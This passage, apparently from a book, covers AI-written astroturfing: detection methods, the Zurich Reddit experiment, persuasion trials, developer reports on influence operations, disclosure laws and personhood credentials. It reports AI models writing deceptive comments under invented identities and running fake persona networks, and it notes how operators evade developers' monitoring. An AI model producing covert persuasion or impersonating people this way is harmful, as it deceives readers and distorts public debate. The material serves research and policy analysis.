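Reputation is missing from the table because it is hard to buy in bulk. A week-old account with no followers is cheap partly because almost nobody sees its posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group's efforts to solve this problem. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write short comments blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills, and to edit long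 work reports about Facebook that covered building believable "daily life" personas, keeping backup accounts and combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements. Most of the posts OpenAI found still attracted little or no response.

### Why the wording no longer gives a campaign away

Investigators found many of the false comments of 2017 because they resembled one another. Software that looks for copied text often breaks each comment into short, overlapping runs of words and compares the results. One common measure of similarity is

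*J* = runs found in both comments ÷ distinct runs found in either.

For example, "The agency should repeal this costly rule now" contains six runs of three words. Replacing "costly" with "expensive" changes three of them, so the two versions share three of their nine distinct runs, and *J* is 0.33. Two strangers' sentences about the same rule would usually share none, so a large batch of comments that overlap by a third stands out even if no two are identical.

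A language model can rephrase the same demand as "My bakery can't absorb another fee like this". That sentence shares no run with the first one, so *J* is zero, as it would be for comments from two independent citizens. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, warns that a model can write millions of such comments, each different. Software can also compare comments by meaning, which would group this comment with others opposing the rule. But real opponents also share arguments, so being in that group isn't evidence of fraud.

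The alternative is to look for signs that a machine wrote the text. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested this on 505,159 AI-written social media posts about 11 controversial subjects, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They compared these with tweets that people wrote before March 2022, when few AI-written posts were in circulation. Accuracy reached 99% when the detector was trained on text from the same model that wrote the posts. It fell sharply under the more realistic assumption that the defender had no access to that model. The researchers also asked 250 people to judge posts, and they were right about the most human-like ones 54% of the time.

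AI-written comments may carry some statistical traces that readers cannot see. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, removed comments from Reddit discussions of the 2016 US election and had GPT-4 write replacements in the style of the original authors. The researchers could not easily tell the real and artificial comments apart by reading them, but a program that represents each text's meaning as a point in space placed them in clearly separate regions. GPT-4's comments were also too agreeable. Given the history of a user who strongly opposed a forum's favoured candidate, it criticised that candidate in fewer than 30% of its comments. Both results come from one older model with its standard settings, so they are a poor guide to what an unknown model would write.

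A series of posts gives a detector more evidence than a single post. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small models play eight political characters in replies to 180 Reddit discussions. The characters were so consistent in tone and ideology that Olejnik suggests looking for accounts that are too consistent. That is plausible, but one of the four models scored all the replies, including its own, and some human partisans are also extremely repetitive.

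For now, detectors are more useful for choosing which accounts to investigate than for deciding which ones to remove, especially because honest commenters use chatbots too.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested hidden AI commenting on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments.

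The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three versions. In the generic version, the models replied to the post without any information about its author. In the personalised version, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from earlier posts. The third version used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. Each time, the system wrote 16 possible replies and posted the one a language model judged most promising.

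The accounts used made-up personal histories to support their arguments. According to the forum's moderators, one claimed to be a male rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers had told the models not to worry about ethics, and one prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. They also wrote that no user had voiced suspicion that the accounts might be using AI.

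Those numbers probably exaggerate the models' advantage. The researchers did not randomly assign some posts to human commenters, so the comparison may partly reflect differences in the posts or in how much effort people put into a reply, since few human commenters write 16 drafts. A delta also records what someone said in public just after an argument, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. Most importantly, everyone who received these comments had asked to hear opposing views.

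The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the accounts had impersonated vulnerable people, and that software had profiled individuals from their posting histories. The moderators added that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics committee again. The committee had earlier called the project exceptionally challenging. It had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

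The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful, and that a study of hidden persuasion could not work if its subjects knew about it. They considered the question important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule. Their argument has some merit, because consenting volunteers may be unusually alert. But the people they experimented on had come to discuss their beliefs, sometimes about painful subjects, and had no say in taking part.

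Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and let the moderators release an archive of the comments. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish its results.

Jaidka and Ahmed analysed that archive in June 2026. It contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, with a median length of 226 words. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model does not have, while only 4% cited formal qualifications. The accounts expressed some disagreement or correction in 93% of comments, but also conceded something in 73%.

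Jaidka and Ahmed report that earlier studies of the forum found most human comments claimed no authority, but they have not yet compared the AI comments with human replies in the same discussions. A language model labelled the comments, and the two human checkers concentrated on the labels for biased reasoning. The paper emphasises confirmation bias but found it in only 24% of comments, less often than several other biases. The archive does not identify which version of the experiment produced each comment, so it cannot show whether the invented identities led to the deltas.

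### What controlled trials show about persuasion

Randomised trials with consenting participants give firmer evidence that language models can persuade. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate a person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would move towards the opponent's position were 81% higher against GPT-4 with those facts than against a person without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person.

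The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found much less benefit from personal information. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to give many facts and pieces of evidence also helped. However, the most persuasive models made more false claims. The tiny gap between the personalised and generic comments in Zurich fits this result better than it fits the 81% figure.

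Models can also move voters' opinions of candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A conversation with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar trials with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

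These participants had agreed to spend several minutes in a conversation, and the model could answer each objection they raised. A reader only glances at a planted comment and may be looking for something else. Hackenburg and colleagues measured part of this difference by giving some people a single 200-word message instead of a conversation. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the messages, depending on the model.

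The study closest to ordinary commenting is *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), which used only written messages. It included three experiments with 4,829 people on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. AI-written messages moved support by a few points on a 101-point scale, about as much as messages by ordinary people. But the participants had been recruited to read the messages. If a comment would move an attentive reader by three points, and only one in 50 people who scroll past it reads it properly, the average effect across everyone who scrolls past is 0.06 points.

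These trials tested how well a single speaker argues. They didn't measure whether an opinion can be made to look popular, which is the main aim of astroturfing. In the focus-group experiment by Weaver and colleagues, a view seemed more common when three people expressed it than when one did. A model that runs 50 accounts can pose as the extra people, and this may make a view seem common even if each account argues weakly.

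### Fake journalists and a research centre with real staff

AI developers have unusual insight into these campaigns because they can see the instructions behind the posts. OpenAI's investigators look for accounts that request suspicious material, then search social media for the resulting text. They ban the accounts and often share their findings with other companies. In its first report on influence campaigns, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI said it had closed accounts linked to such campaigns and had seen no significant increase in their audiences because of its services. The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says* reports five campaigns, several of which used the models to write fake replies to their own posts.

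By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 campaigns. Its reports that year rated several of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for messages that stay within one platform and community, to 6. Ben Nimmo devised the scale before he joined OpenAI, where he is now an investigator.

| Campaign | What the operators used ChatGPT for | Route to an audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese networks, June 2026 | Short comments and cartoons | Mostly fake accounts on X | 1 |
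| International Burke Institute, Russia, August 2026 | Promotional posts and replies | A sham think tank and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Iranian comments, October 2026 | Batches of comments in English and Persian | Social media | 2 |
| Iranian articles, October 2026 | Editing articles and pitching them to editors | Existing online publications | 4 |
| Social Research Center, Russia, October 2026 | Internal reports and some forged material | Unwitting employees and the press | 5 |

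The two campaigns that OpenAI revealed in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, depended heavily on people who did not know whom they were helping. The Russian operators used an invented woman called Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did genuine research in good faith, and much of what it published was their own work, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). OpenAI thinks the operators may have belonged to a reported successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence network, which had used unwitting Americans in a similar way in 2016.

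The Russian campaign mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes an incident in Peru that May. The operators claimed to have posed as the regional education authority and e-mailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles associate with massacres of Polish civilians. The Peruvian and Polish press published stories about the e-mail, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

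ChatGPT played a modest part in this. The operators used it mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and sometimes to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. OpenAI warns that the group also claimed credit in these reports for events it had nothing to do with. A rating of 5 means that prominent people have repeated a message, so it measures how far the story spread, not how many people believed it.

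The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles on the US-Iran conflict under their names. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles, published or republished by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the number grew after war broke out between the two countries in 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that does not show how many people read a particular article. Some pieces appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not check posts before publication.

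The same group also posted batches of AI-written comments, and OpenAI found that they drew few likes, views or replies. The operators, models and general subject were the same for both, but the articles reached more people because editors published them for their outlets' existing readers. The quality of the writing also mattered. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

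The Russian campaign from August had a more elaborate front but a smaller audience. The International Burke Institute's website listed scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 checked articles linked to the site's experts were copied from elsewhere. One paper on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Posts promoting the institute received few views, but the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

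The operators had told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian, and the slips OpenAI's investigators point to are in text ChatGPT did not write. An article on the website called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light" where a German would say *Ampel*. Such mistakes used to be a useful clue in comments too, but language models have largely removed them.

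Commercial operators now sell this kind of work. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like one for hire. It had earlier banned a group of Russian origin that resembled a marketing company and had returned after a previous ban (OpenAI, *Operation “Stop News”*, 2025). In the United States, a video business has combined AI writing with paid actors. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reports that these "ghost creators" reached millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. The business reached this audience without varying its text much, and platforms could presumably have matched the repeated scripts.

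### What a ban can do

Using a commercial chatbot can make a campaign easier to catch, because the company hosting it can have a record of what the operators typed. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Chinese operators used ChatGPT to write their performance reviews. No American company had a comparable record of the instructions Burkhard's managers gave him in St Petersburg. In the deterrence condition, a hosted model can raise the chance of detection, *p*, but the penalty, *F*, is close to zero if the operators only lose an account.

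Operators can also turn to other AI models when one refuses to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later returned with status reports to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described a much larger effort involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local machines, which OpenAI cannot block by closing an account.

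OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes operators who used several companies' models for different parts of a job, so that each developer saw only part of it. The published cases therefore cover only operators who used a monitored service and got caught, and they are weak evidence about careful ones. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to emphasise that its tools made little difference, although these reports include enough screenshots and account names for others to check some of its findings.

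### Swarms of agents, or a shortage of readers?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues expect groups of AI agents, programs that can plan and act with little supervision, to be more capable than a chatbot that writes comments in batches. Each agent would keep a consistent identity and remember past conversations. The group would share a goal, test which messages worked and adjust as people responded, so thousands of accounts could create the appearance of agreement without thousands of employees. The paper warns about what the technology makes possible but includes no measurements of a working swarm.

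Other researchers think audiences are the scarce resource. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the internet already contains far more false material than most people ever see, so making more of it, or making it better, would have little effect unless people wanted it and encountered it. Nimmo has said of propaganda that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes", according to Engadget's *Foreign propagandists continue using ChatGPT in influence campaigns*. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* finds that some AI-enabled campaigns rely on large numbers of poor-quality posts that hardly anyone responds to.

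Most of the documented campaigns support the sceptics. In one Russian case from February 2026, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the likely reason was the popularity of the accounts that posted them. If text were the main constraint, posts from one batch should have done about equally well.

In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the closest case to a swarm that a developer has reported. A commercial service was using Claude to manage more than 100 political characters on X and Facebook. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should like, share, reply to or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the operators cared more about keeping the accounts going for a long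 time than about going viral. The case shows that software can take over much of a human supervisor's job, but not whether the operation changed anybody's opinion.

Low engagement is also better evidence that comments went unseen than that they failed to persuade the people who saw them. A reader who finds ten similar replies under a news story may conclude that most people hold that view, without liking any of the replies. Counting likes would miss this effect, and none of the developers' reports includes a survey of people who saw the posts.

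The Zurich experiment is the hardest case for the sceptics because its accounts did not need followers. Users of r/changemyview read strangers' replies because they have asked for them. Agency officials, legislators' staff and moderators must also read, or at least sort, what strangers send. The campaign against Southern California's heater rules had to influence a board that cast 12 votes, whereas someone trying to shift national opinion through X has to reach millions of people.

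## Laws on AI-written persuasion and the evidence on labels, 2018–2026

Since 2018 several governments have responded to automated persuasion by requiring machine disclosure, which tells readers that software wrote or posted a message. Most older rules on paid speech required sponsor disclosure, which tells readers who paid for a message, and a message can easily have one without the other. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an advertisement from the race for governor of New York that used AI-generated images of the governor, Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, in a conversation that made both look bad. Small text named the campaign of Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, as the payer. The advertisement never mentioned AI, although a New York law requires political advertisers to disclose its use, and the state Democratic Party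 filed a complaint in August.

A lobbying firm could comply with a law requiring disclosure of AI use by adding "written with AI" to 20,000 letters, without revealing which company had hired it. A resident who used a chatbot to put her own objection into good English would have to add the same label, and her letter might then look like one of the firm's.

### California's bot law

California became the first American state to require bots to identify themselves when its legislature passed SB 1001 in 2018. The law took effect in July 2019. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

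- The person used a bot to communicate online with someone in California.
- The person meant to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose was to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message.
- The aim was to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

A clear notice that the account is a bot is a complete defence, even if it omits who operates the bot or who is paying.

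The third condition makes the law narrow. If an automated account called "Dana from Fresno" praises a car's fuel economy and gives accurate figures, it deceives readers about who Dana is, but a court might decide that it doesn't deceive them about the content. The fourth condition leaves out comments to regulators and letters to legislators, a gap that California partly closed with SB 1159 in September 2026.

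California's law defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the posts "are not the result of a person", as quoted in Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). An employee who pastes a model's text into 50 accounts by hand is therefore probably not using a bot. The law also places no duty on the companies that run online platforms.

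SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own and, as Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes, gives private individuals no right to sue under it. Regulators could try the state's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. No public enforcement action under the bot law is known, more than seven years after it took effect. The difficulty of enforcement probably explains this better than a shortage of bots does. Prosecutors would have to prove two kinds of deception by an operator they may not be able to identify, and no agency is specifically responsible for finding violations.

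A 2025 bill, AB 410, was meant to fix several of these weaknesses. It would have removed the tests of intent and purpose, and required bots to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) sets out amendments that added civil penalties and let the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce them. The amendments also limited the bill to bots that operate autonomously and that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. This would have exempted video-game characters, but a campaign might also have avoided the requirements by paying someone to click "approve" on each post.

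The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a duty covering all bots, including harmless ones, would violate the First Amendment. Some chatbots only deliver answers that a person wrote in advance, so regulating the bot also regulates that person's speech. The committee's analysis said in response that the connection to a human speaker is weaker when a model composes its own sentences, and that courts review disclosure rules less strictly than bans. It acknowledged that some bots might follow one person's views so closely that the objection would apply. The question never reached a court because a Senate committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

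### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", who use them for anything beyond purely personal, non-professional activity. Article 50 contains four transparency duties, one of which concerns systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. The other three bear on hidden commenting:

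- **Interaction.** Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- **Marking.** Providers must ensure that generated text, images, audio and video carry a machine-readable mark. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt.
- **Labelling.** Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

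All of these duties now apply. They took effect on 2 August 2026, even though the EU had just postponed other parts of the Act. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The one extension under Article 50 gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to ComplianceHub.wiki, so it ended a few days ago. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

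Article 50's reach depends on details in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts. The guidelines count AI bots on social networks as interactive systems. They also call for AI agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting" as well as their artificial nature. That would add a form of sponsor disclosure, but Article 50 itself mentions only disclosure of the AI. An agent run by a public relations firm might name the firm but not its client.

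If a person rather than the software posts the text, the interaction duty does not apply, because readers are not dealing directly with the system. The labelling duty may still apply. A public relations firm that publishes AI-written comments on an open forum about a proposed tax is a deployer, and taxes are a matter of public interest. The firm can omit the label only if someone has properly reviewed the text, including checking its facts, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. Under the guidelines, the responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find. A firm posting under 50 invented names could hardly comply without revealing that it was behind the comments.

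Some common forms of astroturfing fall outside the labelling duty. A letter sent only to a legislator is private correspondence, which does not count as published. Ordinary advertising copy is exempt unless it makes claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. A fake review of a toaster would probably be exempt too, though Europe's separate ban on fake reviews would cover it. A private individual who posts AI text for personal reasons is not a deployer and so does not have to label it.

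The sponsor may also have no duty under Article 50. According to the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertising agency but doesn't decide whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. The broadband companies behind the false net neutrality comments of 2017 were separated from the fraud by several contractors, and a client that far removed would not have that duty.

### China's labelling rules

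China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which four government bodies issued in March 2025, took effect that September. They require AI services to add visible labels to several kinds of output, including text that imitates human writing or conversation, and to put hidden labels in the metadata of the files they produce. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label.

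Platforms must also check content, and the label depends on what they find. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the content, the platform adds a notice that it may be AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected. A comment copied from a chatbot and pasted into a text box loses the file's metadata, so for comments this system relies mostly on honest users and fallible detection.

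The rules allow a service to supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it. The service must first state the user's labelling duty clearly in its terms, then keep records about that user for at least six months. Investigators can consult these records if the text later appears under a false name.

Of the three laws, China's applies most directly to a person who posts AI text under a human name. It makes no exception for people who sincerely agree with what they post. It would not have applied to the government workers in Zhanggong, because they wrote their patriotic posts themselves.

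| Who is posting | California's bot law | EU AI Act, Article 50 | China's labelling rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated account posing as a voter | Covered if it deceives people about the content to influence an election | Covered | Covered |
| A firm's employee pasting AI text under invented names | Probably not covered | Covered if the text is public and about a matter of public interest | Covered |
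| A private citizen posting an AI-drafted opinion | Not covered | Exempt | Covered |
| A paid person writing by hand | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Whether advertisers use the labels

Disclosure of sponsors has a longer record than disclosure of AI authorship, and compliance has been poor even among people whose names are public. In a check published in February 2024, the European Commission and national authorities examined 576 social media influencers and found that 97% posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. Some of the rest disclosed only some of their advertisements. Platforms' built-in labels, such as "paid partnership", made disclosure easy, but 38% of the influencers did not use them.

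The 2026 midterm elections in the United States were a large early test of AI labels. The country has no federal requirement to label AI in political advertisements, but 31 states had laws on election deepfakes by June, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain deepfakes even if they were labeled.

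By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, had found 164 AI-generated or AI-enhanced advertisements, on which sponsors had spent just under $80 million. The project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that 69% of the advertisements had no AI disclaimer, and that these accounted for 78% of the spending. Sponsors therefore spent an average of about $550,000 on each unlabelled advertisement and $350,000 on each labelled one. By mid-October the project's list had grown to 220 advertisements and more than $137 million in spending. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 27% had a disclaimer.

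The true share with labels was probably lower, because the researchers found AI advertisements partly by searching for AI disclaimers and so were more likely to miss unlabelled ones. The 73% without labels were not necessarily illegal. Some ran in states without a disclosure law, and many state laws cover only deceptive depictions of candidates, so an AI-generated background would not need a label.

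These sponsors were also much easier to hold responsible than someone running sock puppet accounts. American political advertisements generally have to name who paid for them, and a rival campaign is usually watching for violations. Someone who posts comments under false names is already deceiving readers about who is speaking, and would have little reason to be honest about using AI.

### Whether readers notice them

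Readers may not recognise an advertisement even when it is labelled. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested this in *Going Native* (2016) with native advertising, the online successor to the reading notice. They showed 242 people a news web page containing an advertisement that looked like an article, with a disclosure at the top, middle or bottom in one of four wordings. Only 17 people (7%) recognised the article as advertising. Readers were about seven times as likely to recognise it when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it said "brand voice" or "presented by", though the ratio is rough because it is based on only 17 people who recognised the advertisement.

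A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 60 people. A disclosure in the middle of the article caught the attention of 90%, compared with 60% for one at the bottom and 40% for one at the top, where publishers often put it. Still, only 18% recognised the article as advertising, so people can evidently look at a label without taking in what it means. Those who did recognise the advertising generally thought less of the article.

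A label on a comment has even less room for an explanation, and a reader going through dozens of replies may spend a second or two on each.

### What an AI label does to persuasion

Researchers have tested AI labels by showing people the same text with different statements about who wrote it. Readers usually trust text less when they believe AI produced it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it.

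In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that readers rated news headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes the researchers' explanation that participants took the label to mean AI had written the whole text. Readers could make the same mistake about the resident who used a chatbot to correct her grammar.

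A label that lowers trust in a message may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly told participants that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

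The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points, and the labels made no significant difference. Messages labelled as AI were 0.11 points more persuasive than unlabelled ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label might therefore have reduced the average effect by up to about 18% (1.73 ÷ 9.74), but probably not by more. Almost 95% of the participants who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not simply missed it.

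The comparison with the human expert label is less conclusive. The AI label reduced the effect by an estimated 1.04 points relative to the human expert label, and the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 2.89 points. Older participants responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. But comments from strangers do not usually carry an expert's name, so the comparison with unlabelled text is closer to what a labelling law would change.

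*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar split. The label made people think a text about a policy was less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on whether they supported it. This held for both one-sided and balanced texts.

Other studies have found that a label does weaken persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which participants judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. In another, people were more willing to act on a model's advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know which was which. The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues directly measured whether people changed their minds, and a participant can call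 an argument unpersuasive because a machine wrote it but still change their mind a little after reading it.

Gallegos and colleagues' result may not carry over to astroturfing. They chose subjects on which few people had firm opinions, described the AI as an expert, and used messages built on evidence, which can be convincing whoever wrote them. Planted comments often rely on personal experience instead. A comment such as "I lost my health insurance over a missed form" loses nearly all its force if readers learn that no such patient exists, and a label saying that AI wrote it would at least make them wonder. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI text that sounds more human. None of these experiments tested whether labels stop 50 similar comments from making an opinion look popular.

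### When only some text carries a label

If dishonest people ignore a rule requiring labels on AI-written text, the rule may make their text more convincing, because readers can take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote it. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar "implied truth effect" with fact-checking labels on false news. In one experiment, participants who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. Participants who saw warnings on some false headlines were willing to share 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

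AI labels differ from warnings about false news because AI text can be accurate, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The logic does carry over, and some extra trust in unlabelled text is justified. If AI wrote 500 of 1,000 comments and 27% of the AI comments were labelled, the same share as in the midterm advertisements, 865 comments would be unlabelled. AI would have written 365 of these, or 42%. A sensible reader would therefore lower the estimated chance that an unlabelled comment is AI-written from 50% to 42%, while a reader who assumed that the law got every AI comment labelled would lower it to zero.

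The labels also end up on sincere comments rather than covert ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 AI-drafted comments, 80 come from citizens who mean what they say and 20 from a hidden campaign. If half the citizens add a label and the campaign adds none, readers will discount 40 sincere comments, and the campaign's share of the unlabelled AI text will rise from a fifth to a third.

Partial labelling may also reduce trust in everyone. The same paper describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people the same Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Participants trusted a profile less when told that AI had written it, but only if they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A comment section with a few labels is such a mixture. Having no labels would not restore trust, because readers already know that AI text is common.

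Labelling is more likely to work where one organisation controls all the software. A company can make its own customer-service chatbot identify itself every time, and an inspector can check this by starting a conversation. Labels on comments depend on thousands of separate people, any of whom could leave them off.

### Proving that a commenter is a person

One alternative is to check the commenter and ignore how the text was written. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed "personhood credentials". A credential would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person and distinct from its other users, without telling it who they are.

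1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold one of its credentials.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies that number without seeing it.
3. When the holder joins a website, the phone calculates a pseudonym, *H*(secret, website), where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the website that the issuer certified the secret without revealing whose it is.
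4. The same secret and the same website always produce the same pseudonym, so the website can refuse a second account. Another website would see an unrelated pseudonym.

A government agency could use a docket number in place of the website's name. Each person could then comment once per proposal, and nobody could use the pseudonyms to track anyone across proposals. This would have stopped the student who invented names in the 2017 net neutrality docket. It would also have made it much harder for the industry's contractors to comment under real people's names, since they had those people's addresses but would not have had their phones.

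The design protects commenters from the website better than from the issuer, which must first see a passport, a face or some other proof of identity. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues credentials to people who let a device scan their irises, which they can't replace, as they could a password, if the data is stolen. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator barred it from paying people for scans, saying the money could compromise their consent.

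In July 2011, while South Korea required large websites to verify their users' identities, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million people from the operator of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. A credential that reveals nothing to websites would avoid the danger of websites storing such data, but it would give the issuer more power. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics, and people without identity documents might not get them at all. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers so that none has too much power, but someone who enrols with five issuers may then be able to open five accounts.

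This system would not make speakers reveal their names, which is what the courts objected to when they protected anonymous leaflets. It would still, in a sense, require permission to speak, and a person who feared the authorities might not believe assurances about zero-knowledge proofs.

A credential also does not show that its holder is sincere or unpaid. Paid reviewers on Amazon were real customers with established accounts, and South Korea's intelligence service used teams of real civilians to post comments. Soon after World began, traders were reportedly selling verified accounts for $30 or less. If commenters can rent out their credentials, the system only makes fake accounts more expensive.

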